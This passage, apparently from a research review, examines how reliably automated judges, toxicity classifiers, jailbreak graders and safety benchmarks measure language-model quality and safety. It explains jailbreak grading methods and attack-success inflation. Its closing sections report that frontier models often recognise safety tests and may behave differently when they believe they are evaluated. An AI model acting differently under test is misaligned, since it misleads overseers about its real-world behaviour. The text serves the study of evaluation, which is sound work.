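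However, the human scores were too noisy for any judge to match them well. By the formula for averaged ratings in the section on professional translators, the average of three people's scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Two noisy measures of the same quality correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which here is √(0.41 × 0.23), or 0.31. The best judge's correlation was slightly higher than this, so that judge could have been measuring what the people were trying to measure.

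Shared errors also limit how much accuracy improves when judges vote. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent from vote to vote, the majority of five votes will be right 94% of the time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled repeated votes from the same judge and found error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97. With a correlation of 0.7, their statistical model predicts that the five-vote majority would be right only 81% of the time. Combining different models did not make the errors independent either.

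The researchers also had weaker judges debate with stronger ones. Qwen3-4B reached 90% accuracy when paired with GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 had reached 90% alone. The researchers did not record how often their software failed to read a verdict and filled in a default, so some of the apparent gains from debate may be artefacts of those defaults.

### What the 2026 audits measured

Norman and colleagues reported both raw agreement and kappa for all their judges. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with human votes ranged from 79% to 85%, while kappa ranged from 0.376 to 0.511. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than its raw agreement, and they attribute the difference to chance agreement.

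Chance agreement alone cannot explain so large a gap between raw agreement and kappa. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.78. The raw figures exclude pairs that people called ties, but kappa probably includes them. That would fit the 2023 results, where GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included gives a kappa of 0.49. If so, most of the gap comes from the judges' difficulty with nearly equal answers. The practical lesson still holds, because a developer who reads "85% agreement" learns little about how the judge performs on such pairs.

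The low kappas also do not show that the judges are worse than people. In 2023, the human raters agreed with each other 63% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, slightly below GPT-5.4's. Noise in the human votes may also explain why MT-Bench hardly separates GPT-4o from GPT-5.4, whereas *JudgeBench*, which has known answers, shows a large improvement.

A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and 20th on *JudgeBench*. Mixtral 8x22B came last on *JudgeBench*, with a kappa of 0.271. But in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which tested 54 judges on 1,994 items, the same model reached a kappa of 0.813 with human annotators, compared with 0.801 among the annotators themselves. A claim that a judge has reached human level therefore applies only to the kind of task used to test it.

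The audit also measured test–retest reliability, which is how often a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same items again, and position bias, which is how far the share of verdicts favoring one position departs from 50% when each pair is shown in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 but a position bias of 0.192, which means that about 69% of its verdicts went to the same position. Its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable because it showed the same bias each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of only 0.002.

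The audit by Norman and colleagues found little verbosity bias, the tendency to favour long answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In an earlier test, in 2023, Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list each answer already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

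The two tests are not equivalent, and padding still biases some recent judges. Yang, Hou and Yang added a meaningless passage to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. The correlations in the larger audit are also suspiciously small, because with at most 2,391 pairs, even an unbiased judge would typically show a correlation at least 0.02 away from zero by chance.

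### Small changes that should alter the verdict

Tests of position and verbosity bias check that a verdict stays the same when it should. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, also checked that it changes when it should. Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. For each judge, the study measured

- invariance, the share of verdicts that stay the same after an edit that leaves the right verdict unchanged, such as new formatting
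- sensitivity, the share of verdicts that change after a small edit that changes the right verdict, such as deleting "may" from "the method may improve forecasts".

A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity. One that gives every claim the same verdict has perfect invariance but no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity but no invariance.

One language model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then judged whether each edited sentence claimed more than the evidence supported, and only edits whose effect they confirmed stayed in the study. Across seven judges and four domains, invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity averaged 0.319. The table gives some results by type of edit.

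| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| New formatting | No | 0.029 |
| Clauses reordered | No | 0.084 |
| Claim extended to a new domain | Yes | 0.445 |
| Claim extended to a wider population | Yes | 0.299 |
| Intensifier added | Yes | 0.235 |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 0.210 |

The judges responded more often to an increase in a claim's scope than to an increase in its expressed certainty. The difference averaged 0.121 and had the same sign for all seven judges.

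The sensitivity figure probably makes the judges look worse than the people who checked the edits, partly because the people saw both versions side by side while the judges graded each version alone. Chen and colleagues also used a cut-off to convert the judges' numerical scores into verdicts, so a judge could lower its score for an exaggerated claim without changing its verdict. Even so, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered.

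This weakness matters for judging stronger models, although the study did not compare successive generations of models. A weak model's mistakes are often obvious, such as the repetitive answers of LLaMA-13B in 2023, while a strong model's mistakes are more likely to be omitted conditions or overstated results. *Judging the Judges* had already found in 2024 that LLM judges detected completely wrong answers better than partly wrong ones. High agreement with people on the output of weak models is therefore poor evidence that a judge will notice the errors that remain in the output of stronger ones.

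Chen and colleagues also showed that a judge can agree with human labels without assessing quality. A simple program that used only surface features of the two answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, and 55% to 67% of the labels across five public test sets. RewardBench's designers had tried to remove the advantage of long answers, but the shorter answer was then the right one in 59.7% of pairs.

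### What changes when the judge changes

Scores from before and after a judge upgrade are not comparable, though upgrading is the natural way to keep up with better models. Yang, Hou and Yang examined this by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the judge, using Qwen3 models of four sizes and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched human labels on four datasets.

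| Dataset | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, with deliberately misleading answers | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena sample | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| *Judge's Verdict* sample | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

A Qwen3 judge nearly 20 times as large as another was much better on LLMBar but no better on PandaLM or the *Judge's Verdict* sample. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a reliable improvement, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next. None of the MiniMax upgrades produced one. Stronger judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but even MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the two answers were swapped.

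Suppose a chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons under last year's judge, and its successor wins 66% under this year's. The successor may be better, or the new judge may favour its style more. Developers can find out by having the new judge grade the old chatbot's answers too, if they kept them. If they keep the old judge instead, the scores stay comparable, but the judge may no longer be competent to grade the new chatbot's answers. BLEU also became less able to grade newer systems, but its scores remain comparable because anyone can still compute them exactly as in 2002. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes update the models behind their online services without notice, so a developer's judge can change without the developer knowing.

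## Toxicity classifiers and jailbreak graders when failures become rare

Developers also use automatic metrics to measure how often a language model writes harmful text. A classifier or an LLM judge labels each output as harmful or harmless, and the model's score is the share labeled harmful. As models become safer and harmful outputs become rare, harmless outputs mislabeled as harmful can make up most of that share.

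The closest parallel in safety to the history of BLEU is an experiment on toxicity, meaning insults, threats, hate speech and similar language. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) cut a model's automatic toxicity score almost to zero and then had people rate its output.

### Toxicity scores before and after detoxification

Their metric was Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments people had rated for toxicity. Its score estimates the probability that a text is toxic. In the benchmark they used, a language model continues each of 100,000 openings taken from the web 25 times. One of the benchmark's two measures is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

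Welbl and colleagues tried three ways of making a DeepMind model less toxic:

- For the training filter, they removed documents with a Perspective score above a threshold before training the model. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
- For the output filter, the model wrote up to four continuations, and a second classifier picked one that it scored as harmless or, failing that, the least toxic.
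- For steering, a small classifier pushed the model's internal state away from toxic wording while it wrote.

The last column of the table gives Spearman's correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings.

| Version of the model | Harmless openings with a flagged continuation | Toxic openings with a flagged continuation | Correlation with raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44% | 87% | 0.49 |
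| Steering | 25% | 76% | 0.59 |
| Training filter (strictest) | 17% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 5% | 31% | 0.35 |
| Both filters | 1% | 8% | 0.17 |
| Both filters and steering | 1% | 8% | 0.49 |

At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model version, in a sample that deliberately included many texts with high Perspective scores. Average human-rated toxicity fell after detoxification, and it generally fell most where the average Perspective score did. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic.

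The correlations did not decline steadily. With both filters, the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.17, but adding steering brought it back to 0.49, although only three texts in that last sample scored 0.75 or more. Range restriction probably explains some of the falls, since little toxic text was left. Tuning to the metric would explain only part of the pattern. The training filter used Perspective, and Perspective's correlation fell more than the second classifier's, which went from 0.59 to 0.54. But the output filter used the second classifier, and Perspective's correlation was again the one that fell.

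### Which texts drew false alarms

Many of the false alarms were texts that mentioned minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations, but in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. After the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations. The corresponding share for "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

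A classifier can produce such a rise without becoming less accurate. Suppose 4 of every 100 flagged texts contain the word, and the filter removes 86 of the 100 but none of those 4. The word's share then rises from 4% to 29% (4 of the remaining 14).

Perspective also gave higher scores to African-American English, rating 27.9% of tweets in that dialect above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. Nobody rated these tweets for the study, so the gap alone does not prove an error. The model's continuations of the tweets are better evidence. The original model produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for 72% of the African-American English tweets and 59% of the others. Human raters found almost no difference between the two groups of continuations, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10, but they rated only 100 per group and could have missed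 a modest difference.

Filtering the training data passed this bias on to the model. The model became worse at predicting text in general, but the decline was larger for African-American English than for white-aligned English, and larger for text about actresses than for text about male actors. Among ethnic groups, the decline was largest for text about Hispanic Americans. Presumably the filter had removed a disproportionate amount of text in these categories.

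This is a system-dependent bias like BLEU's against rule-based translation, except that Perspective penalises certain topics and dialects. As with BLEU, the bias mattered more once developers had optimised for the score. Unlike BLEU with Systran, the toxicity score did not reverse the human ranking. Welbl and colleagues questioned only whether lowering the score further would make a model less toxic or just remove more harmless text about these groups.

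### The arithmetic of rare failures

A grader's hit rate is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. On average,

measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A grader might catch 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, it catches 90 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 15% of its 585 flags are right.

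| Outputs that are harmful | Measured rate | Flags that are right | Overall accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 95% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 9.3% | 49% | 94.8% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% | 95.0% | 0.25 |

The grader is the same in every row, and its overall accuracy rises slightly as harmful outputs become rarer. But a developer who cuts harmful outputs from 5% to 1% sees the measured rate fall only from 9.3% to 5.9%. A model that produced no harmful outputs would still score about 5%.

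False alarms can also cause a grader to rank models in the wrong order. Suppose that 1% of model A's outputs are harmful and 2% of model B's, and that the grader catches 90% of the harmful outputs from each. Model A often discusses sensitive subjects safely, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of its harmless outputs. Model B gives short refusals, and the grader wrongly flags only 2% of its harmless outputs. A's measured rate is then 5.9% and B's is 3.8%, so the more harmful model looks safer. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the same grader would measure 30.5% and 54.8%, and the order would be correct.

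False alarms raise a model's measured failure rate even when it isn't being compared with other models, and testing more outputs doesn't correct this. Range restriction, a separate problem, makes random errors matter more when systems are close in quality, but it doesn't bias any system's score, and a longer test reduces those errors.

The two problems can occur together. If the false-alarm rate is the same for all models, the ranking of models is correct on average, but false alarms add noise that hides small differences. Suppose two models' true failure rates are 0.5% and 1%. A difference of that size would be statistically significant with about 2,300 outputs per model if the grader were perfect, but would need about 22,600 with the grader in the table.

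### How researchers grade jailbreak tests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Researchers send many such prompts to a model and report the attack success rate, the share of prompts for which a grader labels the model's response as harmful help.

The first jailbreak graders searched each response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted any response without one as a success for the attacker. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but as Mu points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a response can avoid these phrases and still contain nothing useful. Some researchers used toxicity or moderation classifiers instead, although a dangerous answer can be polite. Others asked an LLM judge whether the model had refused, or how harmful its response was.

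Two graders from 2024 tied success more closely to the request. StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has an LLM judge decide whether the model refused, then rate how specific and how convincing the response is. With refusal coded as 1 or 0 and the two ratings rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A response that does not refuse but gets 2 out of 5 for specificity and 3 out of 5 for convincingness scores 0.375, the average of its rescaled ratings, 0.25 and 0.5. Refusal matching would count the same response as a complete success.

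The HarmBench classifier (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a language model trained to decide whether a response carries out a specified harmful behaviour. Vague or very short responses do not count, nor does harmful text on another subject. A clear attempt counts even if it fails, for instance because the code contains errors.

Souly and colleagues tested both graders and several older ones on 1,361 responses. Five hired raters scored how well the jailbreak had worked in each response, and the researchers used the median score, rescaled to 0–1, as the correct answer. The table shows each grader's average overestimate and how closely its ranking of 17 jailbreaks matched the raters'.

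| Grader | What raises the score | Average overestimate | Spearman's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | No stock refusal phrase | 0.48 | −0.39 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | No refusal | 0.35 | −0.29 |
| LLM judge, rating scale | Harmful response | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| LLM judge, rating scale | Breach of ethical, legal or safety guidelines | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench | Clear attempt at the behaviour | 0.01 | 0.82 |
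| StrongREJECT | Specific, convincing help | 0.01 | 0.85 |

With 17 jailbreaks, the negative coefficients could be due to chance, but refusal matching clearly did not rank the jailbreaks correctly. The published errors also imply that it counted about 65% of the completely harmless responses as successes, so a model that never gave harmful help would have had an attack success rate of about 65% on responses like these.

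Mazeika and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using their own labelled responses. Refusal matching matched the human labels 69.9% of the time, compared with 88.4% for an LLM judge based on GPT-4 and 93.2% for HarmBench. The human labellers followed the same criteria as HarmBench's instructions, which somewhat favours HarmBench.

HarmBench also uses one classifier for development and another for the final test, to try to prevent tuning to the metric. Several earlier papers had judged attacks with the same grader used to improve them.

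### Partial, vague and safe answers

Refusal matching overestimated success so badly because jailbreaks often make a model less competent. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. A model can therefore stop refusing but produce only vague or incoherent text.

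StrongREJECT and HarmBench treat incompetent help differently. Suppose an older and a newer model both try to help with 10% of harmful requests, and the older model's answers to those requests average 0.3 on StrongREJECT's scale while the newer model's average 0.8. Both models would have a HarmBench rate of 10%, but their StrongREJECT averages across all requests would be 0.03 and 0.08. Both results are valid because StrongREJECT estimates how useful the model is to an attacker, while HarmBench estimates how often its safeguards fail.

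*JailMeter* (2026), which introduces another grader, found this effect of competence across 12 GPT and Llama models. Small models sometimes had lower attack success rates than large ones because they could not follow complicated prompts and wrote off-target or incoherent responses. A grader that checks only for willingness would count those responses as successes. Overall, attack success fell for newer models, so the remaining false alarms matter more.

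A model may also give safe help, answering the harmless part of a request and leaving out the dangerous part. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), one person labelled 105 responses that an automated grader had already labelled. The grader matched 35 of the 38 responses that the person labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 refusals, but only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help. Mistaking safe help for compliance raises the attack success rate, while mistaking it for refusal leaves the rate unchanged but makes the model look less helpful than it is. Some of the mismatches may be the person's errors, since there was only one human rater, but the gap between safe help and plain refusals is large.

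Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the maximum number of tokens the model could write altered attack success rates by up to 30% under refusal matching. Earlier papers had used different limits, so their results were not comparable.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

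One published comparison failed the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. But the new method had 392 responses to each request, from which a program chose the most promising, while the older method had one. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98

A jailbreak method can look far better just because it gets more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 fifty times and got at least one apparent success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with a similar but not identical grader, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on the same model.

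Repeated tries also make a false alarm more likely. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), if a grader has a false-alarm rate of f and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K harmless responses is 1 − (1 − f)^K. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. A grader probably repeats some of its errors on similar responses, so the real increase should be smaller.

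To show how the second condition can fail, Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both give harmful help on half of the prompts. The grader is 80% accurate on each model, but its errors differ. On the first model, it has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, which gives a measured rate of harmful help of 60%. On the second, its hit rate is 76% and its false-alarm rate is 16%, which gives a measured rate of 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the models are equally safe, and checking that the grader is equally accurate on both would not reveal the problem.

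Some evidence suggests that a grader's accuracy differs between models. One jailbreak's developers noticed that their graders often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful help, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each model and jailbreak method.

The prompts can be faulty too, much as references were for ROUGE. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten prompts about political activities, only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Even a grader that detected compliance perfectly would count answers to the other nine as safety failures.

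### Recent tests against human labels

Several recent studies found close agreement between safety judges and people. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.96 for GPT-4o across eight judging tasks, most of them about harmful or otherwise unwanted output. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports a kappa between 0.81 and 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, with native speakers as raters. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), the majority verdict of three judges matched human labels about 94% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that, on final responses, judges agreed with people (kappa 0.74) slightly better than people agreed with each other (0.68).

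These results are good evidence that current judges can tell clearly harmful text from clearly harmless text. They are weaker evidence that judges can measure rare failures, because three of the four samples had similar numbers of harmful and harmless items. On such a sample, an F1 of 0.96 could come from a hit rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, about a fifth of that judge's flags would be correct.

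The samples are also too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. A judge that makes no mistakes on 100 harmless responses could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 3%. Biskupski and Kleber had only 34 jailbreak responses, all labelled by one person. Presumably about half were harmless, and a judge that made no mistakes on those 17 could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 16%.

Mu compared six jailbreak graders on two sets of human-labelled responses. In one set, which contains no refusals, people had labelled 73 of the 330 responses as successful jailbreaks. On this set, the JailbreakBench grader, an LLM judge that gives a single verdict, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were labelled successful. The most accurate grader, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately. It was 95.2% accurate with a false-alarm rate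 of 3.9%, and StrongREJECT came second at 93.0% accuracy.

If only 2% of such responses were successful jailbreaks, only about a third of JADES's flags would still be correct. This set was harder than a normal test because it left out refusals, but JADES's false-alarm rate was no lower on the other set, which included them, at 5.8%. All the responses came from models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the study does not show how well the graders judge safe but helpful answers from newer models.

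Graders can also make more errors on new material, even when failures are no rarer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that graders validated on one model's outputs did worse on other models and attacks. It used equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and attack, so differences in the frequency of harm cannot explain the drop.

A judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges less reliable on regulated advice, such as financial advice, than on explicit violence. It measured reliability by how consistent the judges were with themselves and each other, so verdicts it counted as reliable could still be wrong. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge of mental health conversations agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of responses, but its kappa was only 0.33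 to 0.39. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced at least 64% agreement.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available models and found that LLM judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe. The measured rate of unsafe responses was 11.1% for plain harmful requests and 18.7% for jailbreaks, and both figures may include false positives.

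The benchmark measures resilience as the difference between the unsafe rates measured with and without jailbreaks. Subtracting would cancel some of the error if false alarms were equally common in both conditions, but jailbreaks change how models write, which could change how often false alarms occur. Three of the five larger models had lower unsafe rates under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues name grader errors as one possible reason, along with real robustness and refusals triggered by the form of the prompt rather than its content.

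## Safety benchmarks as models grow more capable

A safety benchmark can mislead even if its grader makes no mistakes. Its questions may mostly measure general ability, so any stronger model looks safer. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

### Safety scores that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety benchmarks follow general ability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which included maths problems, exam questions and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave each benchmark a weight, chosen so that the models' weighted totals differed as much as possible. That total is the model's capability score:

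capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. This single number captured 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. It was −7.56 for a Qwen 1.5 model with half a billion parameters and 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then computed Spearman's correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

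| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Chat answers, graded by an LLM judge | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Social bias, when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
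| Chatbot Arena | Chat answers, compared by users | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Social bias, when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

QuALITY and GPQA are on the list of safety benchmarks because researchers use them in experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. A model's raw accuracy on such questions does not measure how well people supervise it, so those two high correlations are unsurprising. The results for ETHICS and TruthfulQA matter more, because developers present scores on such benchmarks as evidence about a model's values or honesty.

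Ren and colleagues suggest that benchmarks of moral knowledge tend to follow capability, while benchmarks of behaviour may not. They also warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring how closely each benchmark follows capability. For example, both versions of BBQ concern the same social biases, but the disambiguated version supplies the fact needed to answer, so it is largely a reading test. Its designers included it for comparison, but Ren and colleagues say Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric.

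The choice of formula can also turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 60% confident on every two-option question and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated probability and outcome, is 0.24 for the first and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the second scores better only because it is right more often. On a large set of exam questions, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

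Ren and colleagues judge whether a correlation is high by comparing it with 0.68, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. This comparison makes the safety benchmarks look closer to capability than they are, because their correlations are with a score built from 12 benchmarks, which contains less noise than any single one. If that score captures 71% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks, a typical one correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. Against this 0.84 standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are still almost indistinguishable from capability benchmarks, but Chatbot Arena, at 0.62, is not.

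The correlations also depend on how widely the models vary in capability. A benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.80 across all 26 models would correlate at only 0.32 in a group with a quarter of the spread, by the formula for range restriction. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low, so a developer who tested only leading models could conclude that the same benchmark measures something other than capability. With only 26 models, a correlation of 0.29 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

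### When safety really does improve with ability

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure the right thing, because some safety properties may improve as a result of models becoming more capable. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, and patients benefit whether that improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, although malicious users could do more harm with them.

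"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" argues that safety research should make models safer than ordinary development would, and uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Suppose scores on a safety benchmark typically rise by 3 points for each extra point of capability. A developer releases a model that is 4 points more capable than its predecessor and scores 14 points higher on the benchmark. Ordinary progress would account for 12 of those points, leaving at most 2 as evidence that a new safety method worked. All 14 points may still represent real improvement for users if the benchmark counts dangerous medical errors.

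The correlation between capability and safety benchmark scores cannot show whether a benchmark is valid. It would be equally high if the benchmark were a capability test labeled as a safety test, or if greater capability did prevent the harm. Distinguishing these cases requires evidence from outside the benchmark, such as how often models of different ability cause that harm in use.

When a safety benchmark correlates negatively with capability, a developer could appear to make progress by releasing a weaker model. On the sycophancy benchmark, for example, the more capable chat models were more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues recommend that the designers of every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

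### How well models recognise tests

Growing ability also affects safety tests because capable models can often tell a test from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with newer models and material, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions about whether it comes from a test. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test.

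Both studies report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

When Needham and colleagues tested whether models can recognise evaluations, they found AUROC values of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Across the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo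 Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise evaluations.

Agent tasks made up 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the test transcripts, so a rule that called every chat a test and every agent task real would reach an AUROC of 0.60, well below what the models achieved. The wording of the questions also affects the scores, and using the same five questions for every model understated recognition by up to 0.08.

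Li and colleagues also found that scores depended on which model wrote the transcript. Six models judged real transcripts written by each of the six, and all of them rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the transcripts explained 11% of the variance in scores, enough to change the ranking of models. They therefore recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the model being tested.

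AUROC measures what a model can do when asked, whereas late 2026 figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 concern what the model does unasked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

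Anthropic's own figure is 43%, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The corresponding figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic used different tests and a stricter criterion. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A transcript counted towards the 43% only if it scored at least 6, meaning the readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made.

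### Whether recognition changes the result

A model can consider that it may be in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, and v the share of real tasks in which it believes this. If it misbehaves at a rate of p₁ when it believes it is in a test and p₀ when it does not, and the tasks are otherwise alike, then

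measured rate − real rate = (w − v) × (p₁ − p₀)

The test is misleading only if both factors differ from zero. If w is 96%, v is 10%, p₁ is 1% and p₀ is 5%, the test would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1.2%, while the rate in real use would be 4.6%. The test result would be accurate if the model also suspected a test in 96% of real tasks, or if its suspicions had no effect on its behaviour. AISI's figure is at most an estimate of w, since considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. The figure gives no information about v, p₁ or p₀.

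Anthropic's 43% figure comes closer to measuring an effect, but it is based on a judge's reading of single transcripts. It doesn't show what the model would have done in the same situation if it hadn't suspected a test. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

BLEU's failures were easier to correct because the texts it misjudged did represent the system. A translation program that has not been altered between test and release translates a sentence the same way for a researcher and a customer. Freitag and colleagues could therefore re-rate the existing translations from WMT 2020. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, careful raters will confirm its good score, but that score will still misrepresent its behaviour in real use. Researchers need different outputs to correct this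 problem, while better graders would be enough to fix the errors described in the previous section.

Researchers can measure how cues that suggest a test affect a model's behavior by running the same tasks with and without such a cue, assigned at random. Sorting existing transcripts by whether the model mentioned a test is not enough, because an artificial-looking scenario may both prompt that remark and make misbehavior unusually likely.

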